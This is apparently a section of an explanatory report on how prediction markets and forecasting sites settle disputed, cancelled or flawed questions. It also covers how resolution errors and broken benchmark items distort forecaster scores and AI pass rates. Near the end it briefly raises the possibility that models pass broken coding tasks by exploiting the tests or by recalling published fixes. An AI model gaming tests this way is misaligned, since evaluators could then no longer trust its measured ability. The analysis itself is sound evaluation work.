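That market was still open. Galaxy reports that the implied probability of Yes jumped from 10% to about 80%, and that one trader bought roughly 700,000 Yes shares at around 76 cents each. At 1 p.m. Polymarket posted a clarification, which ended: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes fell below one cent within seconds. Challengers disputed two proposals to resolve the market as No and forced a vote, in which 98.6% of the voting power backed No (The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026)).

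The bonds were too small to discourage anyone with a large position. Two challenges at $750 each cost $1,500, while a trader with 700,000 Yes shares would have been paid $700,000 if Yes won. Challenging was worthwhile for that trader if it raised the chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point.

Supporters of No argued that there was no public evidence of a sale when the deadline passed. A market has to stop accepting evidence at some point, or a company could overturn the result by disclosing an old sale years later. PolymarketGuide describes other Polymarket rules that set a separate, later deadline for evidence. In one market, an earthquake had to happen by the end of July 2025, but the US Geological Survey had until 7 August to list it. Markets on executive orders allowed until noon the next day for the order to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.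 If the order was published after that, the market resolved No even if the president had signed it in time.

The Strategy rules made the sale itself the condition and set no separate deadline for evidence, so Yes was the better reading. If evidence had to arrive by the same minute as the sale, a sale late on the last evening could hardly ever count. The June and December markets in the series resolved Yes without a dispute, but they don't support either reading, because by those dates the company had both sold the bitcoin and disclosed the sale.

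Galaxy calls the clarification a retroactive rule change. It held Yes shares, so it had a stake in that claim, but the rules and the company's filing support its account. Tradesports had also resolved its North Korean missile contract No for lack of official confirmation, but that contract had required confirmation from the start. Polymarket added its requirement after traders had acted on the news.

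Polymarket's clarifications are officially guidance that voters "should consider", but Galaxy says that voters have never overturned one. A trader who said he had lost $500,000 did not blame the voters, because he thought they had to respect whatever Polymarket had written. If he is right, Polymarket's staff effectively decided this market, though without the formal responsibility that Metaculus and Kalshi accept. Polymarket's own rules also prevent it from reversing a result that UMA has finalised, so it has no equivalent of Metaculus's second resolution. In a 2024 case it paid refunds instead.

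### Voters with money on the result

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reported on 18 May that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had gone to arbitration since January, more than in all of 2025. Other outlets still quoted that figure in early June, when the true count was probably higher. Only a small share of markets are disputed, but those disputes involve a lot of money. According to Bloomberg figures in Outlook Money, voters settled 230 contracts in April, up from 79 six months earlier, and the April contracts had more than $1 billion in trading.

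Barron's, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg each examined the voting records. Barron's published its analysis in Devor's article. Chepkova and *Strange Judges* report the Journal's findings, and BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* describes Bloomberg's.

| Analysis | Records examined | Concentration of votes | Conflicts of interest |
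|---|---|---|---|
| Barron's | Random sample of 50 disputed markets over four months | Not measured across the sample | Voters had live bets in 36 of the 50 |
| Wall Street Journal | One year of disputes | Ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes | A voter had a direct stake in about one in five disputes, more than 300 in all |
| Bloomberg | More than 6,400 voting addresses over three years | Nine wallets accounted for about half of all votes | Not among the reported findings |

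The Journal also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. Its estimate of one dispute in five is far below the 72% in Barron's sample. Chance can't explain the gap, since a 72% result in a random sample of 50 implies a true rate between 58% and 83%. The two newspapers covered different periods and may have used different standards for linking a voter to a bet. Neither could find bets made through accounts with no visible connection to the voter, so both figures may be too low.

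In all 36 of the Barron's cases, the voters with bets voted for the outcome that would pay them. An honest trader would do the same, because someone who thinks the answer is No will buy No shares and vote No. To find out whether bets corrupt votes, reporters would need to know how the same people vote when they have no money at stake, or whether they vote against the eventual majority more often when they have a bet.

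UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes were too small to change any result. Polymarket's defence was that voters lose tokens for being on the wrong side. Both defences are reasonable for small voters but weaker for large ones. A voter who will collect $500,000 if a market resolves No, and whose tokens raise the chance of No by two percentage points, gains $10,000 on average by voting No, whatever the truth is. The penalty deters that voter only if they expect to lose more than $10,000. A large voter may also be able to profit without changing the result, because trading continues during the vote. Somebody whose announcement moves the price, as in the Trump–Xi market, could sell before the ruling.

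Someone could also buy enough tokens to win a vote outright. In 2025, the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, or 30% of the average turnout (The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*), which implies a turnout of about 22 million. A newcomer would need about 40 million tokens to cast 65% of the vote against everyone else. These would cost some $20 million at the May 2026 price of 51 cents, but the real cost would be much higher because buying nearly half of all the tokens in circulation would drive up the price. Existing large holders can influence a vote while spending far less.

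The voting group UMA.rocks removed a prominent voter known as Scout over allegations of manipulation. He admitted that he routinely voted on markets where he had bets, but denied doing anything wrong and told the Journal that the alternative to traders with conflicts was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since people who follow a market closely often have money in it. But betting isn't the only way to gain expertise, since Metaculus's administrators and Kalshi's staff also know their own questions well.

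Galaxy wants voters to abstain when they hold a position in the market, which would be hard to enforce because people can vote from one anonymous wallet and bet from another. It also suggests that token holders should not decide high-value disputes. Polymarket's newer US exchange already operates without UMA, but its international site still uses it. Two weeks after the Strategy ruling, the international site had another dispute, over whether an interim deal with Iran satisfied the word "permanent" in a $345 million market (Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). In July a lawsuit alleged that the resolution process was open to manipulation (Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). By October Polymarket was testing a rebuilt system with modular oracles, the components that report outcomes to the market (Smith (2026), in *Polymarket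 Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*).

### The letter or the intent

Following the letter of the criteria is fairest to forecasters, because the text is all they have in common. They can't know what the drafter was thinking, and they shouldn't lose points or money for failing to guess. Strict reading also gives less discretion to a judge with a stake in the answer. The rule on executive orders is harsh, but anyone who reads it can work out how a late publication will count.

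In 2023, UMA voters had to decide whether the US Coast Guard had found the *Titan*, a submersible that imploded on a dive to the ocean floor. The Coast Guard had found pieces of it, but the market's fine print said that pieces without the passenger cabin didn't count. Voters resolved the $2 million market Yes, and critics said this contradicted the text (DL News). If the critics are right, traders who bet No because of the exclusion lost money to people who ignored it.

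One argument for following a question's intent is that people use forecasts to learn about the world, and a literal reading can give them a useless answer. Protos describes a market on whether Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The rules relied on a website, doge-tracker.com, which showed more than $3 billion but took its numbers from DOGE's own false claims. Read literally, the rules gave the answer Yes, even though the total did not reflect real cuts. The Defiant reports that a rival platform, Hyperliquid, has replaced votes with software that settles each market from a source chosen in advance. This removes voters with conflicts of interest, but such software would have accepted the false total.

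One compromise is to follow the wording where it is clear and otherwise use the intent to choose between readings. This would have applied the exclusion in the *Titan* market and resolved the Strategy market to Yes. It works badly for the market on Zelenskyy's suit, because traders disagreed about the intent as much as about the word. It also doesn't help with the DOGE market unless the rules cover the case where a source publishes false data. People also disagree about which wording is clear, and the Strategy traders thought theirs was.

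Judges who look to intent also need to be consistent, and UMA voters have not always been. PolymarketGuide compares two markets from 2025 whose rules both allowed resolution from credible news reports. The market on New York's Democratic mayoral primary resolved Yes based on news reports, before the official count. In the Detroit Grand Prix market, voters insisted on waiting for the race organisers. Traders could not have predicted this difference from the rules.

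The right amount of latitude therefore depends on who is judging. A Resolution Council that is publicly identified and has no bets can reasonably judge what a question was for. Anonymous voters who may have bets need tighter rules. Galaxy proposes that Polymarket fix the criteria when a market opens and state whether the event or its confirmation has to meet the deadline. However, fixing the criteria completely would also prevent the early corrections that Metaculus allows when a contradiction is found before anybody has much at stake. Drafters can avoid some conflicts between wording and events by stating the question's purpose in the criteria. For the Strategy market, they could have written, "This market is about whether the company sells, not when it announces the sale. A sale by May 31 counts if the company discloses it by June 30."

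## Cancelling a question, and the alternatives

Sometimes neither Yes nor No is a fair answer, however the judges read the criteria. The organisers can then cancel the question and score nobody, or resolve it to a value between the two. Their choice also affects later questions, because forecasters learn in what circumstances a site cancels and adjust their probabilities accordingly.

### Metaculus's two labels

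Until April 2023, Metaculus recorded every cancelled question as Ambiguous. It then added a second label, Annulled, for questions where the facts are clear but the criteria don't fit them, and kept Ambiguous for those where nobody can establish what happened. Forecasters get no score in either case. The distinction still helps anyone judging how well a site writes its questions, since better wording would have prevented many of the Annulled cases but few of the Ambiguous ones.

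Metaculus typically resolves a question as Ambiguous when there is no clear consensus about the facts. In 2022 it asked *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?*, with a threshold of at least 100 troops. Some had clearly entered in February, and probably more than 100, but administrators had no good evidence of the number, so none of the 760 forecasters got a score. Another question, on the average price of a ransomware kit, relied on an annual Microsoft report, but that year's edition left the figure out and administrators found no substitute.

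Metaculus gives three main reasons for annulment. Its examples predate the new label, so the site recorded them as Ambiguous at the time.

One reason to cancel a question is that it was underspecified. *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (Mati_Roy, 2020) did not clearly define "ignition", which can depend on the fusion method and on what counts as energy going in. Metaculus cancelled the question on 16 December 2022, three days after the US government announced a fusion experiment that released more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though far less than the lasers drew from the grid. A question on whether Russia would order a "general mobilization" had a similar problem when Russia ordered a partial one.

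A question can also depend on an assumption that turns out to be false, as the one about Facebook's news feed did. A question may also assume that a source will keep calculating a figure the same way. For 2021, one source estimated the world's homicide rate at 5.8 per 100,000 people and another estimated it at 5.0, so the answer to whether the rate would exceed 5.5 could change if the named source switched methods. After a large change, Metaculus tries to use the old method or a similar source, and annuls the question if it can do neither.

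The third reason is what Metaculus calls imbalanced outcomes. For example, it asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. One credible news report would have been enough for a Yes, but to establish a No, administrators would have had to search the whole industry for unreported losses. A question on whether customers of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX would manage to withdraw assets had the same fault, because only someone with inside knowledge of FTX's withdrawals could have confirmed that none had gone through.

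Some annulments are planned. Metaculus runs pairs of conditional questions, such as "If it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" and "If it does not rain today, will it rain tomorrow?" If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the second question and scores the first. It also annulled *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* (2021), which asked whether its own forecasters would anticipate such an attack. Forecasters know in advance what would cause an annulment, so they can answer the conditional question as written.

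### RAND's platform and Manifold

Other sites have left more to the judgement of whoever runs the question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative was a public forecasting site, now closed, run by the research organisation RAND. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the team "sole discretion to decide what the correct answer is" and had no rule on cancellation. According to its archive, the site and its predecessors published 409 questions and scored 298. The archive doesn't explain what happened to the other 111. Some may have been cancelled, and others may still have been open when the site closed.

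Manifold is a play-money prediction market where the users who create markets also resolve them. Under Manifold's *Market details*, a creator can choose "N/A", which reverses every transaction in the market. Moderators can do the same to a vague market whose creator has become inactive, according to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*.

The reversal includes profits that traders have already taken. If someone bought a share at 20 cents and sold it at 60, having correctly predicted that the price would rise, an N/A resolution takes back the 40-cent profit. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the Manifold user dreev says this always surprises people and thinks creators should use N/A only as a last resort.

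Dreev also describes how a dishonest creator could exploit N/A. The creator opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. If aliens come, the creator wins. If they don't, the creator complains that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens and offers everyone their money back. A commenter on the essay points out that ordinary traders can do something similar. A trader who notices an ambiguity can keep quiet and bet on the more profitable reading, then try to avoid a loss by demanding N/A if the creator rules the other way.

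### How cancellation changes the best forecast

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, everyone will hear about it and the question will resolve Yes. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that the organisers will be unable to confirm this and will annul the question.

Out of 100 such questions, 20 resolve Yes, 40 resolve No and 40 drop out. A proper scoring rule applied to the remaining 60 rewards forecasters for reporting 20/60, or 33%, even though the event is only 20% likely. On those 60 questions, a forecaster who reports 33% gets an average Brier score of 0.222, and one who reports an honest 20% gets a worse score of 0.240.

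The general formula uses *q* for the probability of the event, *s*₁ for the chance that the question escapes annulment if the event happens, and *s*₀ for the chance that it escapes annulment if the event doesn't happen:

Best report = *q* *s*₁ / [*q* *s*₁ + (1 − *q*) *s*₀]

An annulled question adds nothing to a forecaster's score, so only the cases that aren't annulled count, and the formula gives the share of those that resolve Yes. If *s*₁ and *s*₀ are equal, they cancel out and the best report is *q*. This supports dreev's rule of thumb for markets that N/A may be the fairest result if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whichever way the underlying question turned out.

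The best report rises as No gets harder to establish. For the event with a 20% chance, it is 71% if the organisers annul 90% of the non-events and 96% if they annul 99%. If they can never establish a No, every scored question resolves Yes, and the best report is 100% for any event with some chance of happening. On Metaculus, it would be 99.9%, the highest probability the site accepts.

Metaculus worries that experienced forecasters would notice this pattern and raise their probabilities on similar questions. Its policy is therefore to annul any question that has no clear way to resolve No, even if the event happens. In the formula, *s*₁ becomes zero as well, and nobody gets a score. The policy works only if administrators never make an exception. If they accepted even one Yes in ten after a dramatic event, the questions that weren't annulled would still all resolve Yes, and the best report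 would still be 100%. The policy can be unpopular because administrators have to cancel a question whose answer everyone knows.

Metaculus applied the same reasoning to the Kyiv question. If it had left the question open after the unclear events of February 2022, the question could only have resolved Yes, if a larger force entered the city later that year, or Ambiguous, if none did. It could not have resolved No, because Russian troops might already have met the condition.

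A commenter on dreev's essay describes a Manifold market on the 2024 US presidential election that ended up with a one-sided rule. Its candidate list did not include Kamala Harris, and nobody could add her after Joe Biden withdrew. The moderators decided to cancel the market only if she won. After they announced this, a share in Donald Trump would pay out if he won and be refunded if Harris won, so it was worth nearly a dollar whatever his real chances were. The moderators changed the title to explain the condition, which was fair to new traders, but anyone who looked only at the price would have thought the election was almost decided.

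The forecast can also affect the chance of cancellation. In another of dreev's examples, someone asks a market whether they would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, and promises to resolve the question N/A if they decide against buying it because of the market price. A trader who thinks the headset would disappoint has little reason to bet on No. If the bet lowers the price and the asker doesn't buy the headset, the trader only gets their money back. If the price recovers and the asker buys the headset and loves it, the trader loses. The market price will therefore tend to be too favourable to the headset.

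The problem is much smaller when cancellation is rare. If a site cancelled 8% of its questions about events with a 20% chance, and the event had not happened in any of the cancelled cases, the best forecast to report would be only 22%. The large distortions come from questions where one answer is much harder to prove than the other, and a question writer can often spot these in advance.

Organisers can also ask forecasters for the chance of cancellation. Metaculus had a side question on whether the Kyiv question would resolve as Ambiguous. The side question shows a community forecast of 50% from 28 forecasters, and it resolved Yes. In the example above, a reader who saw a 33% forecast and a 40% chance of annulment could multiply 0.33 by 0.60 to get the 20% chance that the question would resolve Yes. That 20% would equal the chance of the event only if the organisers never annulled a question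 when the event had happened.

### Refunds, split payouts and the last price

When a market can't be resolved as Yes or No, the exchange still has to decide what to do with the traders' money. It can refund what each trader paid, pay 50 cents for every share (a 50–50 payout), settle at the last price before trading stopped, or choose a figure that seems to fit what happened.

Traders who expect one of these settlements will include it in the price. The table shows the fair price of a Yes share for the same event, which has a 20% chance of happening, assuming the question is cancelled only if the event doesn't happen. For the last-price rule, it also assumes the price stays steady until trading stops.

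| What happens on cancellation | Half of non-events cancelled | All non-events cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 33 cents | 100 cents |
| 50–50 payout | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Settlement at the last traded price | 33 cents | 100 cents |
| Fixed payout of 20 cents for Yes | 28 cents | 36 cents |

The 50–50 price in the middle column is 40 cents, with 20 cents from the 20% chance of a dollar and 20 cents from the 40% chance of 50 cents. Under the last-price rule, the share is worth 20 cents plus 40% of its own price *x*. Solving *x* = 20 + 0.4*x* gives 33 cents, the same as a refund. All the prices are above 20 cents because every rule pays or refunds something to Yes holders when the event hasn't happened.

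A 50–50 payout favours whoever holds the less likely side, though it looks neutral. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and half the cases where it doesn't happen end in cancellation. The fair price of a contract paying $1 if the event happens is then about 10 cents with refunds and 29 cents with a 50–50 payout. Equal payouts make more sense when two outcomes tie. The law firm Steptoe gives the example of the National Football League's Most Valuable Player award for 2003, which Peyton Manning and Steve McNair shared, so paying 50 cents on each player would have matched the facts.

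Dreev suggests something similar for events that only partly happen. A creator who thinks an outcome was three-quarters of the way to Yes can pay Yes holders 75 cents. This keeps more information than N/A and doesn't take back earlier profits. But the creator has to defend a number instead of a Yes or No, and a creator who holds shares could choose a number that benefits them.

Refunds are the easiest option to explain, but the hardest to carry out once traders have sold their shares and withdrawn their profits. According to PolymarketGuide, Polymarket refunds only trades made before it announced a problem, and doesn't give refunds just because traders disagree about a market. It has sometimes compensated traders for an incorrect resolution. For example, it paid them a dollar a share after a baseball market resolved to the wrong team.

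The last-price rule lets traders keep earlier profits, but the last price may be a poor basis for payouts. By the time an exchange stops trading, people may have spent hours arguing about the wording, so the price reflects their guesses about the ruling. The exchange could instead use a price from before the argument started, which was the traders' estimate of the event itself if they had not expected a cancellation. But if the event is over by the time trading stops, the earlier price ignores whatever people have since learned about what happened.

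### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, which Bad Bunny headlined. Trading volume was more than $47.3 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket. Cardi B appeared briefly among other entertainers, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone.

Steptoe reports that Polymarket resolved its contract Yes because she had been there live and in person. Kalshi's more specific rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". Kalshi decided it was unclear whether she had sung, and then used a clause that gave it discretion over ambiguities its rules did not address. It froze trading and settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No.

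A Yes share paid a dollar on Polymarket and 26 cents on Kalshi. A trader who had bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket, expecting one of them to pay a dollar whatever happened, would have received only 26 cents for the pair. The opposite pair would have paid $1.74.

Metaculus might have labelled the two contracts differently. Polymarket's dispute was about what "perform" meant, which is a fault in the question. Kalshi had largely settled that meaning, but said it could not establish whether a woman moving her lips on stage was singing. That is an uncertainty about the facts, which is closer to Metaculus's Ambiguous label.

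Kalshi also had a good case for resolving the contract as No. Its rules excluded dancing without singing, and Cardi B had no microphone and did not audibly sing. On that reading, holders of No contracts received 26 cents less per contract than they should have. However, the complaint that Steptoe describes came from a trader who had bet on Yes. The trader complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700, alleging that the settlement broke federal law.

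If the last trade took place after Cardi B had appeared, the 26-cent price was mostly a forecast of how Kalshi would settle the market, and Kalshi then settled it at that price. Traders who expect a market to settle at its last price also have a reason to push that price in their favor before trading stops. Steptoe advises exchanges to explain in advance how they will handle ambiguities and to limit their discretion. Kalshi had disclosed its discretion, but that did not help traders work out what a contract would be worth if Kalshi used it.

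### Rewriting the question

Organisers who find a problem early can change the wording and keep the question open. On 14 December 2021, an administrator reworded the RAND Forecasting Initiative question *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31 2022*, which was then on one of the site's predecessors. The new text required at least 50,000 Russian troops wearing Russian insignia to enter Ukraine. It counted the separatist-held parts of the Donbas as Ukrainian territory, but not Crimea. An invasion that Ukraine repelled would also count, "provided more than 50,000 Russian troops enter", so the text still gave conflicting answers for a force of exactly 50,000.

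The revision changed the event that people had already forecast. A forecaster might have put the chance of any incursion at 40% and the chance of one with 50,000 troops at 25%. Anyone who updated that day lost little, but anyone who didn't visit the site for a month left an outdated forecast standing. The full-scale invasion began ten weeks later and was large enough to count under almost any definition. If Russia had instead sent only 10,000 troops into the Donbas, the change would have decided the result, and forecasters would have had reason to dispute its fairness.

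Minor errors may not need any intervention. A commenter on dreev's essay mentions a market on whether the Washington Wizards would win a basketball game in Detroit, though the team playing there that day was the Golden State Warriors. Traders recognised the typo, the Warriors won, and the market resolved Yes without a dispute.

A site can also cancel the flawed question and open a corrected one. This loses the earlier forecasts, but nobody gets a score for a question they didn't answer.

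### Moving the closing date back

Organisers can distort forecasters' incentives by changing the period they score, even if they leave the question's wording and resolution alone. For example, a question might ask whether an event will happen within two years. If the event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first year, a 20% chance at the end of the second and a 60% chance of not happening at all, the honest forecast at the start is 40%.

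Suppose the site closes a question as soon as the event happens and averages each forecaster's score over the time the question was open. Out of 100 such questions, 20 close with a Yes after one year, so the first-year forecast makes up their whole score. It makes up half the score on the other 80, of which 20 resolve Yes and 60 resolve No. In the first-year forecast, Yes therefore has a weight of 20 + 10 = 30 and No has a weight of 60 / 2 = 30, so the best forecast for that year is 50%.

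Cancelling a question creates the same kind of distortion as closing it early. Cancellation gives some outcomes no weight, while early closing gives extra weight to some Yes results. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) conclude in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule is not proper. Averaging scores only up to an early resolution can make a site's scoring rule improper.

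Metaculus solves the problem by averaging over the whole scheduled period and giving everyone zero for the time after the event. The first-year forecast then counts for half the score on all 100 questions, so forecasters again do best by reporting 40%. But those who were right about an early event get a disappointingly small score. Many of them would prefer retroactive closure, where the site moves the official closing date back to just before the event and averages over the shorter period.

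Metaculus allows retroactive closure only if the timing is unknown and unrelated to the outcome. Bad weather may delay a rocket launch by a month without making the rocket much more likely to fail, so closing the question just before the launch favours neither answer. Snap elections don't meet this condition, because governments tend to call them when they expect to win. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an election after one year, which the government would have a 70% chance of winning, and otherwise an election after two years, which it would have a 40% chance of winning. The government's overall chance of winning is 55%, but with retroactive closure the best forecast to submit during the first year is 60%.

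Metaculus once approved a retroactive closing date for a question about when the number of working satellites in orbit would exceed 5,000. The question was to close on the day of the launch that took the count past 5,000, so its closing date was also its answer. Metaculus now ignores retroactive closing clauses when it resolves a question, even if they are in the published text.

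## How flawed questions and items distort scores

Organisers can cancel a flawed question only if somebody notices the flaw. If nobody does, a wrong resolution counts towards every forecaster's record, and a broken test item towards every AI system's pass rate. The harm depends on how common the flaws are and whether they affect all competitors equally.

### Wrong resolutions

Suppose an event has probability *p*, and the organisers record the wrong outcome on a random share *e* of their questions. A question can then resolve Yes because the event happened and they recorded it correctly, which has probability *p*(1 − *e*), or because it didn't happen and they made a mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)*e*. Adding the two gives:

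Chance of a Yes resolution = *p*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting the chance that the question will resolve yes, whether correctly or by mistake, instead of the event's true probability *p*. For an event with a true probability of 2% and a resolution error rate of 5%, the best report is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 6.8%.

| True probability | Best report, 1% errors | Best report, 5% errors | Best report, 10% errors |
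|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 23% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 98% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 88.4% |

The lower error rates in the table are realistic. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) cites a rate of 1–5% for questions that a search-based AI system resolved. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) reports an expert forecaster's check of 100 resolutions by the paper's AI system. The expert found one Yes that should have been No, one No that should have been Yes, and two questions that the system should have annulled. Two flipped outcomes in 100 suggest a rate of 2%, although a sample that small is compatible with rates up to about 7%.

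Under the Brier score, forecasters gain little by adjusting for these errors. In the 2% example, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.0657, and one who reports 6.8% expects 0.0634. The errors themselves have a much larger effect on the score, since the honest forecaster would expect 0.0196 without them.

Organisers who know the error rate can correct the scores afterwards. For random flips, the corrected score is:

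[(1 − *e*) × score for the recorded outcome − *e* × score for the opposite outcome] / (1 − 2*e*)

If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a 2% forecast gets a corrected score of −0.053 when the recorded outcome is No and 1.014 when it is Yes. If the event didn't happen, the organisers record No 95% of the time, so the corrected scores average 0.0004, the score the forecast would get without recording errors (0.02²). *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses the statistician Ferro's more general version, which has separate error rates for a false Yes and a false No. The paper also explains that the correction fails if, among questions with the same true outcome, errors are related to the forecast. This probably happens in tournaments, because administrators are more likely to make mistakes on confusing questions, and forecasters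 tend to give those questions middling probabilities.

### The loss of discrimination

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts. The analyst first groups similar forecasts into bins, such as all those between 10% and 20%, and then calculates:

Brier score = calibration − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration is the average squared gap between a bin's mean forecast and the share of its questions that resolved Yes, so lower is better. Refinement is the average squared gap between each bin's share of Yes resolutions and the share across all questions. It measures discrimination, or how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of Yes resolutions. Murphy called refinement "resolution", and *Calibeating* (2022) uses "refinement" for the variation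 left within the bins, where lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 questions a 20% chance of Yes and another 50 an 80% chance, and 10 of the first group and 40 of the second resolve Yes. Her calibration term is zero because the share of Yes in each group matches her forecast. The overall share of Yes is 50%, so refinement is 0.3² = 0.09, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and her Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

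If the organisers then flip 5% of the outcomes in each group, the shares of Yes become 23% and 77%. Refinement falls by 19%, to 0.27² = 0.0729. The calibration term rises to 0.0009, so she looks slightly overconfident. Her Brier score worsens to 0.178.

The 19% loss depends only on the error rate. Random flips at an error rate of *e* change every bin's share *o* to *o*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*, and change the overall share in the same way. The gap between them is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, and the squared gap by (1 − 2*e*)², which is 0.92 for an error rate of 2%, 0.81 for 5% and 0.64 for 10%.

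In tests on about 1,500 questions, Bosse and colleagues measured a refinement of 0.085 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.076 for GPT-5 and 0.054 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If 2% of the outcomes were flipped at random, the true values would be about 0.092, 0.082 and 0.059. The flipped outcomes would leave the order unchanged but narrow the measured gaps, making them harder to tell apart from luck. In the example with two groups, the forecaster's lead over someone who always says 50% falls from 0.09 to 0.072. Organisers would need over 50% more questions to detect the smaller lead with the same confidence.

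### Confident forecasts under the logarithmic score

If the organisers resolve a yes-or-no question the wrong way, a forecaster who gave probability *p* to the true outcome loses ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] under the logarithmic score and 2*p* − 1 under the Brier score. At 90% confidence these losses are 2.2 and 0.8, and at 99.9% they are 6.9 and 0.998.

To see the effect on a ranking, imagine 100 events that all happen. One forecaster gives each event a probability of 99.9%, and another gives each 95%. The first scores better on every question.

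| Outcomes flipped | Log score at 99.9% | Log score at 95% | Brier score at 99.9% | Brier score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.001 | −0.051 | 0.0000 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | −0.070 | −0.081 | 0.0100 | 0.0115 |
| 2 | −0.139 | −0.110 | 0.0200 | 0.0205 |
| 3 | −0.208 | −0.140 | 0.0299 | 0.0295 |

Two wrong resolutions are enough to put the better forecaster behind under the logarithmic score, and it takes three under the Brier score. Bosse and colleagues' expert found two wrong resolutions in 100.

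Paleka and colleagues calculate the best limit *t* for a forecaster who never goes below *t* or above 1 − *t*, assuming that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With random flips, the best limit is 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*), or about 9% when the error rate *e* is 5%. This improves the expected score only from −0.550 to −0.545, and adjusting every forecast by the formula above would give −0.543. The gain is larger if most events are nearly certain one way or the other. For an event with a 2% chance, reporting 6.8% improves the expected score from −0.285 to −0.248. Metaculus's limits of 0.1% and 99.9% cap the loss from any one error at 6.9, which is still enough to cancel the benefit of hundreds of correct forecasts.

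### Flawed items and the pass rate

For AI evaluations, let *r* be the share of flawed items, *a* the pass rate on sound items and *b* the pass rate on flawed ones. Then:

Observed pass rate = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

The evaluator usually wants to know *a*. The observed rate underestimates it if the flaws make items harder to pass, as wrong reference answers do, and overestimates it if they make items easier, as incomplete tests do.

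Flawed items can make scores too low. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, and compared eight models on the old and new versions. Accuracy rose by an average of 30–40 percentage points on items where the wording or the reference answer had been wrong, and by 7–10 points overall.

SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, seems to have errors in both directions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, yet the best score had reached 80.3%. Passing every sound task would give a model only about 70%, so at least 10.3 points of that score must come from broken tasks. The model therefore passed at least 34% of the broken tasks (10.3/30), though this minimum depends on which count of broken tasks is right.

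| Estimate of broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (AI agents with a human reviewer) | 531 | 56 (28%) |
| 219 (OpenAI's overall figure of 30%) | 512 | 75 (34%) |
| 249 (software engineers) | 482 | 105 (42%) |

These minimums assume the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90% of them, it must have passed 58% of the broken ones.

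Incomplete tests explain some of these passes, but the software engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks that the engineers considered broken mainly for other reasons, such as tests that require details missing from the instructions.

A model can pass a task of that kind by guessing the missing detail, perhaps from the style of the surrounding code. It may also have seen the original fix in its training data, since many of the tasks come from public software projects, or it may have found a way to exploit the tests. The auditors could also have been too strict in judging the task flawed. It's impossible to tell from the score alone which explanation is right. This matters because guessing a project's conventions is a useful skill, unlike remembering a published fix.

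The formula also puts bounds on the pass rate for sound tasks. With 30% of tasks broken, a score of 80.3% means that the model passed between 72% and 100% of the sound ones. The best score eight months earlier was 23.3%, which means that model passed at most 33% of the sound tasks. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore rose by at least 38 percentage points. Broken tasks could account for small differences between recent models, but not for the overall improvement.

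### Random noise and systematic error

If two models have the same pass rate on flawed items, the flaws only shrink the gap between them. When 30% of the items are flawed, a 10-point difference on sound items appears as 7 points. The better model still has the higher expected score, and enough additional items of the same quality will show which model that is.

Adding more items doesn't remove the distortion if the flaws favour one model. Suppose model A passes 90% of sound items and 30% of flawed ones, while model B passes 85% and 50%. If 30% of the items are flawed, A scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72% and B scores 74.5%. In general, if *r* is the share of items that are flawed, the model that is weaker on sound items scores higher overall when its advantage on flawed items, multiplied by *r*, exceeds its disadvantage on sound items, multiplied by 1 − *r*. At *r* = 30%, a 12-point advantage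 on flawed items outweighs a 5-point disadvantage on sound ones.

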